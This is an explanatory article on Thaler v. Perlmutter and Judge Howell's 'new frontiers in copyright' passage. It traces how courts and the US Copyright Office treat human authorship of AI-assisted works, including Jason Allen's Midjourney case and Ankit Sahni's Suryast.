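# Judge Beryl Howell's remarks on generative AI as "new frontiers in copyright"

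## What did Judge Howell decide in Thaler v. Perlmutter?

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is a US copyright case about a picture that a computer system produced. Stephen Thaler, an AI developer from Missouri, tried to register the picture with the US Copyright Office and named the system as its author. When the Office refused, Thaler sued it and its head, Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights. On 18 August 2023, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Office. Her fifteen-page opinion, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), is almost entirely about whether copyright can exist in a work that no human had any part in making. She decided that it cannot, and a federal appeals court later affirmed her decision, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of the appeal, *DOJ files SCOTUS brief opposing Thaler's bid to overturn human-only creation* (2026). In a single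 paragraph near the end, she looked beyond the case to artists who use AI as a tool, and wrote of "new frontiers in copyright".

### What copyright protects and what registration adds

The Copyright Act of 1976, the statute in force, gives authors exclusive rights, including the rights to copy and distribute, in "original works of authorship" fixed in a tangible form, such as ink on paper or a file on a disk. Copyright does not extend to ideas, methods, systems or discoveries, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment and Cross Motion* (2023) notes. For example, a painter can stop other people from copying a painting of a harbour but not from painting the harbour themselves.

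Copyright attaches as soon as the author creates a work, without an application. A claimant can separately apply to register the work, and if the Register finds that copyright can cover it, she issues a certificate that, among other things, allows the claimant to sue for infringement. Howell explained that the certificate only confirms a copyright that already existed. More important for Thaler, if the Office rightly refuses to register a work because it is not the kind of thing copyright covers, the work never had a copyright.

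"Original" has a technical meaning in copyright law, which the Supreme Court set out in 1991 in *Feist v. Rural*, a dispute over copied telephone listings. The author must have created the work independently rather than copying it from other works, and the work must show at least a minimal degree of creativity. Beauty, commercial value and hours of effort do not count toward meeting this test. The test presupposes an author but does not determine who can be one, and the Act does not define "author". The Supreme Court has long described an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin", and the Copyright Office has for decades applied a human authorship requirement, under which copyright protects only works with a human author.

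A court's holding is its ruling on the question it had to decide. A dictum (plural dicta) is a remark the judge did not need to make to decide the case, and later courts are free to disregard it. Howell's paragraph on new frontiers is a dictum. Thaler's lawyers, Abbott, Lamoureux and Neri (2023), argued in *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment and Brief in Support Thereof* that the Office had only dicta to support its human authorship requirement, and that the two cases in its practice manual predated the first modern computers.

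### Three refusals

On 3 November 2018, Thaler applied through the lawyer Ryan Abbott to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture dating from 2012. The application and later letters are in the Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (2022). The form lists the author as "Creativity Machine", Thaler's name for his system, and describes the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". Thaler claimed the copyright for himself through "Ownership of the machine". A note added that he wanted to register the picture as a work made for hire, meaning that the law treats an employer as the author of what an employee makes on the job.

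An examiner refused to register the picture on 12 August 2019, citing Thaler's own word "autonomously". Abbott asked the Office to reconsider. He agreed that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" but argued that no statute explicitly required a human author. He wrote that protection would serve the Constitution's aim of encouraging new works, since the people who own and build creative machines respond to financial incentives even if the machines do not. He also warned that the human authorship requirement would reward dishonesty, because a machine's owner could put their own name on the form and probably not be caught. The Office replied on 30 March 2020 that Thaler had provided no evidence of "sufficient creative input or intervention by a human author".

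A second request, in May 2020, largely repeated the first. The Office's Review Board, the last stage of appeal inside the agency, rejected it on 14 February 2022 in a letter that appears in Abbott and Lamoureux's *Appellant's Appendix*. The Board was not persuaded by the warning about dishonesty, since a knowingly false statement in an application is a crime. It accepted Thaler's statement that no human had contributed to the picture. In a footnote that became important in later disputes, the Board explained that it did not have to decide when human involvement in a machine's output would be enough for copyright, because Thaler had not argued that a person helped to make the work. That question was therefore no longer part of the case when it reached court.

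### Why the court had so few facts

Thaler sued on 2 June 2022 under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows a court to set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. He moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on 10 January 2023, and the Copyright Office did the same on 7 February.

Thaler's motion contained an account that the Copyright Office had not heard before. His lawyers wrote that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work" and that the system was entirely under his control. They made these statements in the part of the brief on work made for hire, probably because courts look at how far the hiring party controls the manner and means of the work when deciding whether someone is an employee for copyright purposes. Abbott and colleagues therefore needed to present Thaler as controlling the machine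 the way an employer controls an employee.

The U.S. Copyright Office objected that Thaler had not mentioned this in his application or in either request for reconsideration. It added that copyright requires a person to direct the specific contents of a picture, not just direct a machine to make art. In a March 2023 reply, Thaler's lawyers, Abbott and Lamoureux, denied that they were adding anything. They correctly noted that their letters to the Office had already described him as the system's owner, user and programmer. But they also insisted that the machine had created the artwork autonomously, and that they were not likening it to simple editing software.

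Howell sided with the Office. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had when it decided. On this record, she wrote, Thaler had "played no role" in using the AI to generate the picture, had never tried to correct that impression, and was "too late" to change the facts now. In her first footnote, she added that his statements about developing and prompting the system (giving it text or other input to tell it what to produce) implied a degree of human involvement that was "entirely absent" from the record.

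One could dispute Judge Howell on a minor point, since the 2019 letter does call Thaler the machine's user, but this probably made no difference. Even in the reply brief, his lawyers maintained that the machine had worked autonomously. They had reason to, since Thaler wanted a ruling that copyright can cover a machine's own work, and evidence that he had shaped the picture himself would have made that ruling harder to get.

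### From the statute to the 1909 Act

Much of Thaler's brief dealt with how he would have acquired the copyright. His lawyers argued that the owner of a creative machine owns what it makes, just as the owner of a cow owns her calf. Howell thought this "put the cart before the horse", because there was nothing to own if no copyright existed. The only question left was whether copyright covers a work that a computer generates autonomously.

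Howell accepted Thaler's premise that copyright has repeatedly expanded to cover new technology. The 1976 Act expressly covers media "now known or later developed". But she read the law as always requiring human creativity, even when people use new tools to express it.

Howell began with the text of the Copyright Act, which protects works of authorship and requires a work to be fixed by its author or under the author's authority, so there has to be an author. Using two dictionaries, she defined an author as an originator with the capacity for intellectual, creative or artistic labour. Thaler's lawyers had also consulted a dictionary, and found that an author is "one that originates or creates something" and that "one" can be a person or a thing. Dictionaries do not seem able to settle the matter, and Howell relied on them only briefly. She based the presumption that an author is human on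 "centuries of settled understanding".

She traced that understanding to the Constitution, which empowers Congress to grant authors and inventors exclusive rights for limited times to promote "the progress of science and useful arts". She reasoned that the founders expected these rights to serve the public by encouraging individuals to create, and that non-human actors need no such encouragement. She also cited the Copyright Act of 1909, under which only a "person" could secure copyright for "his work". Congress replaced that Act in 1976, but according to the House report on the new law, the standard of authorship carried over "without change".

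Thaler reasonably replied to this history that companies, which are not human beings, have counted as authors for more than a century. Howell answered in a footnote that the work-for-hire rules assume a human maker. The statute refers to an employee's work within "his or her employment", and the alternative route requires a signed agreement, which a machine cannot enter into. The point about pronouns is weak because the Act also uses "him or her" for copyright owners, many of which are companies, as Thaler's lawyers had noted. The Copyright Office had given a better answer in its 2020 letter, which said that a human being still prepares the work on an organisation's behalf when the organisation is the legal author.

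### The photograph, the revealed book and the garden

Precedents make up the largest part of her reasoning. None involved a work generated by AI, but several concerned works that a person had made with something nonhuman, and these are the most relevant to artists who now use AI.

The oldest is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, from 1884. Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, had made a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and a lithographic company that copied it argued that a photograph has no author because the camera merely reproduces what is in front of it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the copyright. The finding of fact in the case was that Sarony made the picture "entirely from his own original mental conception". He had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. Howell read the decision as based on the human being's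 involvement in the work and "ultimate creative control" over it. The phrase is her own generalization from the justices' list of what Sarony had done, and later readers could apply the idea to other machines.

The second case concerned *The Urantia Book*, a collection of questions to spiritual beings and their answers. A foundation registered the copyright in 1956, and in 1990 Kristen Maaherra began to distribute the complete text on computer disks. Both sides believed that the beings had written it, according to the Chicago-Kent College of Law's *The Case of Celestial Copyright* (2014). The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held in 1997 that copyright does not protect the creations of divine beings and that the book needed "some element of human creativity". The court found that the people who received the revelations had supplied it by choosing and formulating the questions and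 then selecting and arranging the answers. Copyright therefore protected the book.

Howell compared the Urantia ruling with two similar cases. In 2000, a New York court found a valid copyright in a book that began as nearly thirty notebooks of what a woman believed a "Voice" was dictating, because she and two collaborators had revised and edited the notes. In 1941, a California court found no infringement where the defendant copied messages that the claimant attributed to a spirit, and the claim did not concern the claimant's own style or arrangement. These cases seem to protect a person's asking, selecting and editing, but not necessarily the words the person received. Howell did not discuss another passage in the Urantia ruling that Thaler's lawyers had cited, in which the Ninth Circuit said that the copyright laws "do not expressly require 'human' authorship" and mentioned the controversy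 over computer-generated works without resolving it.

In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit found the human contribution insufficient for copyright. The claimant had planned a garden and the initial arrangement of its plants, but the garden owed its form to the forces of nature. Sarony had also planned his photograph before taking it, but his choices determined what it would look like, whereas a planting plan leaves much of a garden's appearance to growth and weather. Thaler's lawyers objected that the claim to the garden had failed partly because the garden lacked a fixed form, and that nature has no intelligence while Thaler's machine has artificial intelligence. Howell addressed neither objection. She did not derive a test for AI-assisted works from the cases on the photograph, the book and the garden, and she did not need one to decide Thaler's case.

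The last precedent she cites, *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), involved a macaque that photographed itself. The case supports her decision less directly than the others because the Ninth Circuit held only that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act.

### The holding

Thaler could cite no case in which a court had recognised copyright in a work that originated with a non-human, and Howell granted the Office's motion. Her holding is narrower than some of her language, such as the statement that human authorship is "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She concluded that the Office acted properly in refusing to register "a work created absent any human involvement". She did not decide whether copyright can cover a picture that someone has shaped by prompting an AI system, choosing among its outputs or retouching the result, because the case did not raise that question.

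## What does the "new frontiers" passage say, and what do lawyers take from it?

Howell herself raised some of these undecided questions in a two-sentence paragraph, followed by a citation, on page 13 of the opinion. It comes just before she explains why Thaler could not change his account of how the picture was made.

### The passage, clause by clause

Howell began by saying that "we are approaching new frontiers in copyright" because artists are putting AI "in their toolbox". Tools have users, so she was describing people who make art with AI, whereas Thaler had told the Copyright Office only that he owned a machine that made art. The toolbox image also fits her account of copyright's history, in which even new tools need a "guiding human hand".

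Her second sentence explains why these artists pose a problem. She referred to the "increased attenuation of human creativity" from the making of the final work, meaning that the link between the two is getting thinner. A painter puts each brushstroke on the canvas. A photographer arranges a scene and lets the camera record it. Someone who types a description into an image generator leaves the system to settle every line and colour that the description does not mention. Howell wrote that this distance would raise "challenging questions", but not that it would disqualify the artist. She listed four questions, which in plain words are:

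1. How much does a person have to contribute before the law treats the user of an AI system as the author of what it produces?
2. How far does the resulting copyright in the image extend?
3. How can anyone judge whether a work is original when nobody knows which earlier works the developers used to train the system?
4. How can copyright best encourage people to make creative works with AI?

She ended the list with "and more", and cited a 2022 letter from two senators that touched on incentives.

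Courts can decide how much input authorship requires, how far protection extends and whether a work is original, because disputes over particular works depend on these points. How best to encourage creative work is largely a question for Congress. Howell also seems to assume that at least some users will obtain protection, since she wrote of "the protection obtained" over an image. She asked what would "qualify the user of an AI system" as an author, which leaves out people who merely develop or own one. The word "qualify" implies a threshold, but she did not suggest what it might be, such as a number of prompts or a kind of contribution.

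These concerns date back to at least 1965, when the Register of Copyrights saw "difficult questions of authorship" in computer-made works, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). Twelve days after Howell's 2023 ruling, the Office published a notice asking the public, among other things, whether a person using generative AI should ever count as the author of its output. The Office received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them about copyrightability. It had started its work on AI early that year, so the notice was probably not a response to Howell.

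### Why the passage is a dictum, and what a court can do with it

Howell's next sentence is "This case, however, is not nearly so complex." Because Thaler's application had ruled out any human role, she could have left out the paragraph on new frontiers without changing her reasoning or the outcome, which makes the paragraph dictum.

Even Howell's holding binds only the parties. Other judges, including those in her own courthouse, follow a federal trial court's decision only if they find it persuasive. The "new frontiers" passage is dictum, which carries even less weight, and it does not state a rule that anyone could follow.

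A later judge could still use her list to organise a harder case, for example by deciding whether the user is an author before deciding what the copyright covers. The passage is probably more useful to lawyers who want to keep her holding narrow. Suppose someone copies an artist's AI-assisted picture and defends the copying by quoting Howell's statement that human authorship is "a bedrock requirement". The artist's lawyer can answer that, five pages later, Howell treated the position of people who use AI as an open question.

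Lawyers still rely on some copyright dicta decades later. In 1951, a federal appeals court in New York remarked that a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental variation and copyright it. Jason Allen, an artist who is suing the Copyright Office in Colorado over a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney, relies on that remark. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) answers that the remark was a dictum and concerned only a person's own accidents. Howell's paragraph offers much less to a lawyer who needs an answer than the 1951 remark, which at least gave the two sides a proposition to argue about.

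### How lawyers read it in 2023

Commentators wrote about the ruling within weeks and differed mainly in how much encouragement they found in the passage. The law firm Cooley found the least. Its *District Court Confirms 'Human Authorship' Requirement, Sets Copyright Boundary for AI-Generated Works* (2023) lists the questions in bullet points and adds that other courts may take them up. The summary is accurate, but it omits the sentence about attenuation, Howell's only explanation of why the questions are hard.

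The law professor Eugene Volokh went further in a blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright for Certain AI-Generated Works, but Maybe Yes for Others* (2023). He wrote that Howell had "reserved the question" of whether a user could own an AI system's output by contributing enough to it, for instance through sufficiently detailed prompts. "Reserved" is a fair description, since she raised the issue without deciding it, but the example of detailed prompts is Volokh's. He compared choosing and wording prompts to the way the compilers of *The Urantia Book* chose and worded their questions. He added that the prompts would have to contribute expression and not just an idea, and that the user might also need to do something with the results, such as selecting and arranging them.

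In *When Can Human Input Render AI Work Copyrightable?*, Higgs, Rubin and Schwartz (2023), three partners at the law firm Morrison Foerster, read the Urantia case more narrowly. They say the Ninth Circuit protected the book only as a compilation, so copyright covered the selection and arrangement of the revelations but not the individual revelations. On that view, an artist who relied on the case could claim copyright in a sequence of AI-generated pictures but not in any single picture. Howell's summary of the case does not settle the disagreement, because she credits both the questions and the arrangement of the answers.

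Higgs and colleagues read the new frontiers passage more hopefully, as suggesting that "some amount of human input into a generative AI tool" could make a person an author. Howell's phrasing gives this some support, because someone who asks how much input is necessary usually assumes that some amount would be enough. But that amount might be large, and the input that counts might be retouching by hand rather than anything the user types into the system. The firm disclosed that it represented Kristina Kashtanova, an artist who was then applying to register *Rose Enigma*, so it had a client with an interest in the question.

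Their article explains why the open question matters more than the ruling. Few applicants tell the Copyright Office that no human had any part in their work, so the holding affects few people. But GitHub reported in February 2023 that its coding assistant, Copilot, generated 46% of the code of developers who used it. If those developers do not count as authors of the generated code, their employers may have no copyright in much of what they regard as their own software.

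A 2023 note on JD Supra, a website for legal commentary, gives the boldest reading: "a different record could produce a different result". Its writers suggested that Thaler could have explained to the Copyright Office how he had developed and used the machine, and therefore to whom the picture "owes its origin". Howell did tie her answer to "the record designed by plaintiff", so a different record would certainly have changed the question before her, but it is much less clear that Thaler would have won. Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, and it still refused to register his picture unless he disclaimed the part that Midjourney had generated. Thaler's work as a developer might have helped him even less, because Howell's question was about users.

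### Creative control cuts both ways

The passage contains no test, so people on both sides may look for one in Howell's reference to "ultimate creative control" over Sarony's photograph, on page 8 of the opinion. An artist who rejects hundreds of images and keeps one has the final say over the work, which is one natural meaning of "ultimate" control.

The Copyright Office had already used the same phrase against such artists in March 2023, five months before the ruling, when its guidance said that users lack "ultimate creative control" over how AI systems interpret prompts. The Office relies on that guidance against Allen and compares prompts to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. Howell was writing about control over the work, while the Office was writing about control over how a system carries out instructions. An artist could have the first without the second, and Howell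 did not indicate which one a user of AI would need.

A strict standard of control could also cause trouble for photographers. Higgs and colleagues describe a Copyright Office listening session at which a National Press Photographers Association representative worried about pictures that sports and nature photographers take with timers and triggers. In Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025), Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, noted that copyright can protect a photograph even if a bird swoops into it without the photographer noticing. He saw no reason why randomness in an AI system's output should count against the user. Shubha Ghosh of Syracuse University agreed that unintended features can become part of a work, but he thought that AI supplies far more of the creativity than its user does and that it is hard to work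 out how much a prompt contributed. Ghosh's objection seems stronger than Lee's argument when the prompt is short, but it weakens as the user specifies or edits more of the picture.

### What the higher courts did

Thaler appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, where a three-judge panel unanimously ruled against him on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett wrote the court's opinion, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). She argued that the text of the Copyright Act, taken as a whole, makes sense only if authors are human. Under the Act, a copyright belongs first to the author and generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and an owner has to sign a document to transfer the copyright. The Act also refers to authors' nationality and to the intentions of joint authors, while it treats machines as tools. Millett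 did not regard any one of these provisions as decisive. In the nineteenth century, for example, married women could be authors even though the law did not allow them to own copyrights.

She also inferred that Congress had adopted the Copyright Office's existing view of authorship when it passed the Act in 1976. *Thaler v. Perlmutter: Human Authors at the Center of Copyright?*, a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, calls this inference striking and notes that the Office had formally adopted its requirement only three years earlier. Millett did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. Howell had drawn on the Constitution's purpose as well as the statute, so the appeals court ruled on a narrower basis, leaving open whether Congress could amend the Act to protect machine-made works.

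The appeals court came closest to addressing Howell's question about human input when it answered Thaler's complaint that the human authorship requirement leaves works made with AI unprotected. Millett replied that the author only has to be a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Read alone, this could mean that anyone who runs an AI system is the author of its output. The Kluwer Copyright Blog post comes close to that reading and predicts that Allen's case will reduce the requirement to a formality.

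That goes too far, given what follows in the opinion. Millett noted that the Copyright Office had refused to register AI-generated images in Kashtanova's comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and that some people disagreed with such decisions. She called these disagreements "neither here nor there" because Thaler had listed the machine as the sole author. Her remark about people who create, operate or use AI is therefore probably a dictum too, and like Howell, she gave no threshold.

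Thaler did argue that he was the author himself, because he had made and used the machine. The appeals court held that he had waived this argument, meaning he had lost the right to make it. Howell had found that he gave it up before the Copyright Office, and his opening brief on appeal challenged her finding in a single sentence, which the court considered too little. The court therefore never examined what he had done with the machine.

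In October 2025, Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Abbott asked whether copyright can cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". This question is broader than the one Howell answered, because it could cover a picture to which someone contributed indirectly, perhaps by prompting. The government initially chose not to respond, but the Court asked for a response, according to a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2025).

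The government's lawyers then argued that the case raised only the question of whether a machine can be an author, according to a 2026 summary by the law firm Sterne Kessler. They considered it a poor case for settling how copyright applies to people who use AI, the issue Howell had left open, because Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution. Thaler replied that the Office was already rejecting works that involved extensive human prompting, and that the Court should not wait years for appeals courts to disagree with one another.

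On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The refusal is not a ruling on the merits and sets no precedent. The D.C. Circuit's decision stands and binds the federal trial court in Washington, but not the court in Colorado that has Allen's case.

These appeals left all four of Howell's questions unanswered. Millett set aside the dispute over human input, did not discuss the scope of protection or the effect of training data on originality, and left policy arguments to Congress and the Copyright Office. She quoted Howell's "bedrock requirement" but not the new frontiers passage. Her closest remark was that a court should not wade into "technologically uncharted copyright waters" to decide what would be good policy. The Copyright Office's 2026 brief against Allen does not quote the passage either, and it cites only the appeals court's decision from the *Thaler* litigation.

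In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office said it expected courts to give "further guidance on the human authorship requirement" for specific uses of AI (quoted in NYU's *Human Input Necessary for Copyrightability of Works Created with Artificial Intelligence*). Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) identified Allen's case, still pending in late May 2026, as a possible source of that guidance.

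## How much human input makes an AI-assisted work copyrightable?

The Copyright Office, rather than a court, has given the fullest answer so far to Howell's first two questions, on when a user counts as an author and how far the copyright in the result extends. It answers both by examining a work part by part and treating copyright as covering only the parts that a person authored. A picture can therefore have a human author and still contain a great deal that anyone may copy.

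### The Copyright Office's test

In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that using AI to assist human creativity does not affect an artist's copyright, while nobody has copyright in material whose expression no human sufficiently controlled. It decides the cases in between on their facts. Copyright can cover these contributions:

- Human-made material that is still perceptible in the output. If an illustrator uploads her own drawing and an AI system colours it, she has copyright in the drawing as it appears in the coloured version.
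- Creative selection, coordination or arrangement of material in the output, such as the order of AI-generated pictures in a book.
- Creative changes to the output, such as repainting a face by hand.

Prompts alone do not make the user an author, at least "based on the functioning of current generally available technology".

The Office had already reasoned this way about Kashtanova's comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kashtanova had made the pictures in Midjourney by trial and error, with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office decided that this did not make Kashtanova the author of the pictures. It issued a new registration that covered the text and the way Kashtanova had selected the pictures and arranged them with the text on each page. It added that copyright could also protect edits to individual pictures. A rival publisher therefore could not reprint the book, but could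 probably sell one of its unedited pictures as a poster.

By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. In May 2026 the Register told senators that the number had passed 7,000, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The applicants had stated on the form that they were not claiming the AI-generated material. This is still a small number for an agency that examines about half a million applications a year. The actual number is probably higher, because the Office relies largely on applicants to tell it how they made a work.

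### Why the Office considers prompts insufficient

Copyright does not cover ideas, so the Office's main objection is that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas" (Barry Sookman, *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, 2025). On this view, the AI system rather than the user expresses the idea as a particular picture.

As an example, the Copyright Office wrote a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat. The cat wore glasses and smoked a pipe, as instructed, but the "highly detailed wood environment" was missing, according to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). The system also added details that the prompt had not mentioned, including the cat's breed, the clothes under its robe and its human hands, according to the TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office*. The same prompt can also produce a different picture each time.

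The Copyright Office wrote that the final picture reflects "acceptance of the AI system's interpretation" and not authorship, no matter how many times the user revises the prompt. *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, from the copyright blog The Illusion of More, compares such acceptance to claiming copyright in something one has found.

Unpredictability is an imperfect guide to authorship. If an image generator always returned the same picture for the prompt "a cat on a sofa", a user who had tried the prompt before could predict the result exactly but would have contributed no more to it. A painter who flings paint at a canvas can be the author of the painting without being able to predict where the drops will land. The Copyright Office's stronger argument is that a short prompt leaves nearly every detail of a picture to the system. That seems right for most prompts, but less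 obviously right for one that runs to several pages.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Allen's lawsuit is the main test of this reasoning. He applied on 21 September 2022 to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which had won a state art competition. He named himself as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked for his prompts.

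Allen would not disclose his prompts, because revealing them might be like "explaining a magic trick" and make the picture seem less impressive. He described them only in general terms, as covering the subject, type of scene, tone, use of colour, composition, and style or era. Midjourney produced four candidate images for each of his 624 or more prompts, and he used a feature that generates four variations on a chosen image, similar in style and composition. After accepting one image, he enlarged it, used Photoshop to "beautify" details and correct flaws, and enlarged it again with another AI program.

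The examiner agreed that Allen had added "new creative authorship" to Midjourney's image, and offered to consider registration if he limited his claim to that contribution. When Allen declined, the Office refused to register the picture. It then rejected two requests for reconsideration, so he sued in Colorado on 26 September 2024.

His secrecy about the prompts may have hurt his case. The court will normally consider only the administrative record, which contains only his description of the kinds of things he typed. The government's lawyers point out that he never claimed to have specified the number of people in the scene, the colours of their dresses or the position of the light sources. Some of his prompts may have done so, but without them the case is a poorer test of detailed prompting than the total of 624 prompts suggests.

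### Cameras and commissioned artists

Allen's main argument is an analogy with photography. He told the Office that a camera captures the picture, yet nobody doubts that the photographer is the author, according to Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection?*. In his August 2025 motion for summary judgment, he relies on the *Sarony* case and says that Sarony had human assistants as well as a camera. Allen argues that he likewise used his prompts to work toward a specific mental picture, and that they easily meet the low standard for creativity in *Feist*. He accuses the Office of trying to "police a creator's methods", according to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025).

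Allen also alleges a double standard. As IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) summarises his claim, photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the picture or the camera produces something unexpected, but the Office expects AI users to control the expression precisely. Allen argues that many existing registrations would be invalid if the Office applied its rule consistently. On 3 September 2025, Edward Lee, the law professor who sees no reason to count randomness against AI users, filed an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party) supporting Allen's motion, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind Thaler's case.

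In its reply of 16 January 2026, the government agrees with Allen that using a machine does not disqualify an author, and that an author need not make the work by hand. It also accepts that the picture may be creative, but objects that the creativity in Midjourney's image was not Allen's. This is a good answer to his reliance on *Feist*, because a low threshold for creativity does not help someone claim creativity that came from elsewhere. The number of prompts does not help him either, since effort does not count under *Feist*.

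The government extends the Office's comparison with a commissioned artist, arguing that a collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one does not become the author of the painting. Courts have ruled similarly in real disputes. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what her company's software should do but wrote none of the code, and the court held that she was not an author. A home builder lost in 1990 even though he had given the draftsmen a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan and approved the finished drawings.

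A 1991 case, *Andrien*, went the other way. The claimant had assembled a set of maps and given a printing firm detailed directions as it combined them. He could be the author because the printers did not change the substance of his expression, and their work amounted to "simple transcription". Together, these cases suggest that authorship depends on how much the helper has to invent. An AI user whose instructions left the system almost nothing to invent could reasonably claim to resemble Andrien, but it is hard to imagine a written prompt that achieves this for a complicated picture.

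The evidence suggests that Midjourney added many details that users hadn't specified. One prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers with different shapes, shades of green and eye colours. Midjourney's instructions warned users that if they asked for a party with "no cake", the picture would probably include a cake, and that the system would randomise anything they left out.

The government's comparison has weaknesses. When a court rules against the client, the programmer or painter still has a copyright, but if Allen has no copyright in Midjourney's image, nobody does. The government also says that Allen could only accept or reject each image as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the variations feature. He could steer the composition over several rounds by choosing an image and asking for others like it. However, a client can also point to a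 sketch and ask for more like it, so this probably makes Allen more like an attentive client than a painter.

On photography, the government answers that copyright does not cover everything in a photograph. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), the court held that a photographer's copyright in a picture of a man carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church did not extend to the pose, the clothes or the church against a bright blue sky. This answer addresses the scope of a photographer's rights, but only partly addresses the alleged double standard. The government cites no case in which the Office made a photographer disclaim the parts of a scene that were there by chance, though the Office wanted a disclaimer from Allen.

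A ruling for the government might not apply to the tools that artists use now. In a footnote, its lawyers say that the case does not concern models released in early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. They also say the record contains no evidence that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. With a newer system, a user can keep most of a picture and change one sleeve. That makes it much harder to argue that prompts are only repeated attempts at a whole picture, though the system still determines how the new sleeve is drawn.

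### What a limited registration would protect

The government says Allen "likely could have successfully registered" the picture if he had disclaimed Midjourney's image. His copyright would then have covered his Photoshop edits and any other changes he authored. He could have sued someone who reproduced the whole picture, since the copy would include those edits.

Allen could not have stopped anyone from copying Midjourney's image as it was before he edited it, which the government printed in its brief next to the final version. Someone working from the final version could also have copied whatever Midjourney had supplied. According to the government, the subjects, poses, composition and lighting are nearly identical in the two versions, so a painter could reproduce the whole scene and leave out only Allen's retouching. The government compares his position to that of a publisher who adds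 an introduction and illustrations to a novel that is out of copyright, and who can protect only those additions.

Even this narrow protection was uncertain. The examiner had accepted that Allen's edits were creative, but in its final decision the Office said he would have to file a new application and explain why they amounted to authorship. Edits that only corrected flaws might not qualify as authorship.

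The Office requires a disclaimer when a work contains more than a trivial amount of material that the applicant cannot claim, whether or not AI was involved. The disclaimer is short and doesn't have to list tools or percentages. It matters because a registration certificate creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid and the stated facts are true. If Allen had registered the entire picture, anyone he sued would have had to overcome that presumption. An applicant who leaves out the disclaimer can also lose the registration. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated one because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude another person's material.

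The government says that disclaimers show the public what a copyright covers, but they do so only roughly. A note excluding "AI-generated material" would not show which parts of Allen's picture he had retouched, so a court would have to work that out if he sued someone.

### Suryast: starting from a photograph

Ankit Sahni's picture *Suryast* raises the same questions on facts more favorable to the artist. According to the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, Sahni gave an AI image app called RAGHAV his own photograph of a sunset, a copy of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a value for how strongly to apply the painting's style. He describes his copyright applications in several countries as "legal test cases". The Indian copyright office initially registered the picture with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors.

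The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture in December 2023 because it found that the AI tool, not Sahni, had generated the expressive elements. Sahni's company sued in a federal court in California on 8 May 2026, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026). In its complaint, the company says he supplied "the baseline creative elements", as PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026) reports. The company also accuses the Office of applying a blanket rule without examining what he did.

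IP & Media Law Updates suggests that Sahni's case may be stronger than Allen's, because both the photograph and the chosen style are visible in the result, and it is unclear what he would have to disclaim. The point about the photograph is persuasive. The Office's 2025 report, published more than a year after the refusal, recognises copyright in human-made work that remains perceptible in the output, and Sahni's sunset seems to fit that description well.

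Sahni's choice of style supports his claim much more weakly. Van Gogh's painting is in the public domain, and deciding to imitate it looks like an idea rather than expression. The government makes the same point against Allen when it distinguishes the idea of a style, such as Renaissance art, from its expression. The Office could therefore ask Sahni to disclaim the brushwork and colours that RAGHAV produced, and register what remains of his composition.

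Such a registration might add little to Sahni's existing rights. Copyright in the photograph arose when he took it, and someone who copied its composition from *Suryast* might infringe that copyright. The suit matters mainly for the picture's painted look, the part Sahni did least to create.

### What the two courts could decide

Neither artist is likely to get a registration directly from the court. Both sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the government argues that a judge who finds a refusal unlawful can only send the application back to the Copyright Office for "renewed consideration". According to IP & Media Law Updates, even that remand could be substantial if it forced the Office to examine each artist's creative control individually.

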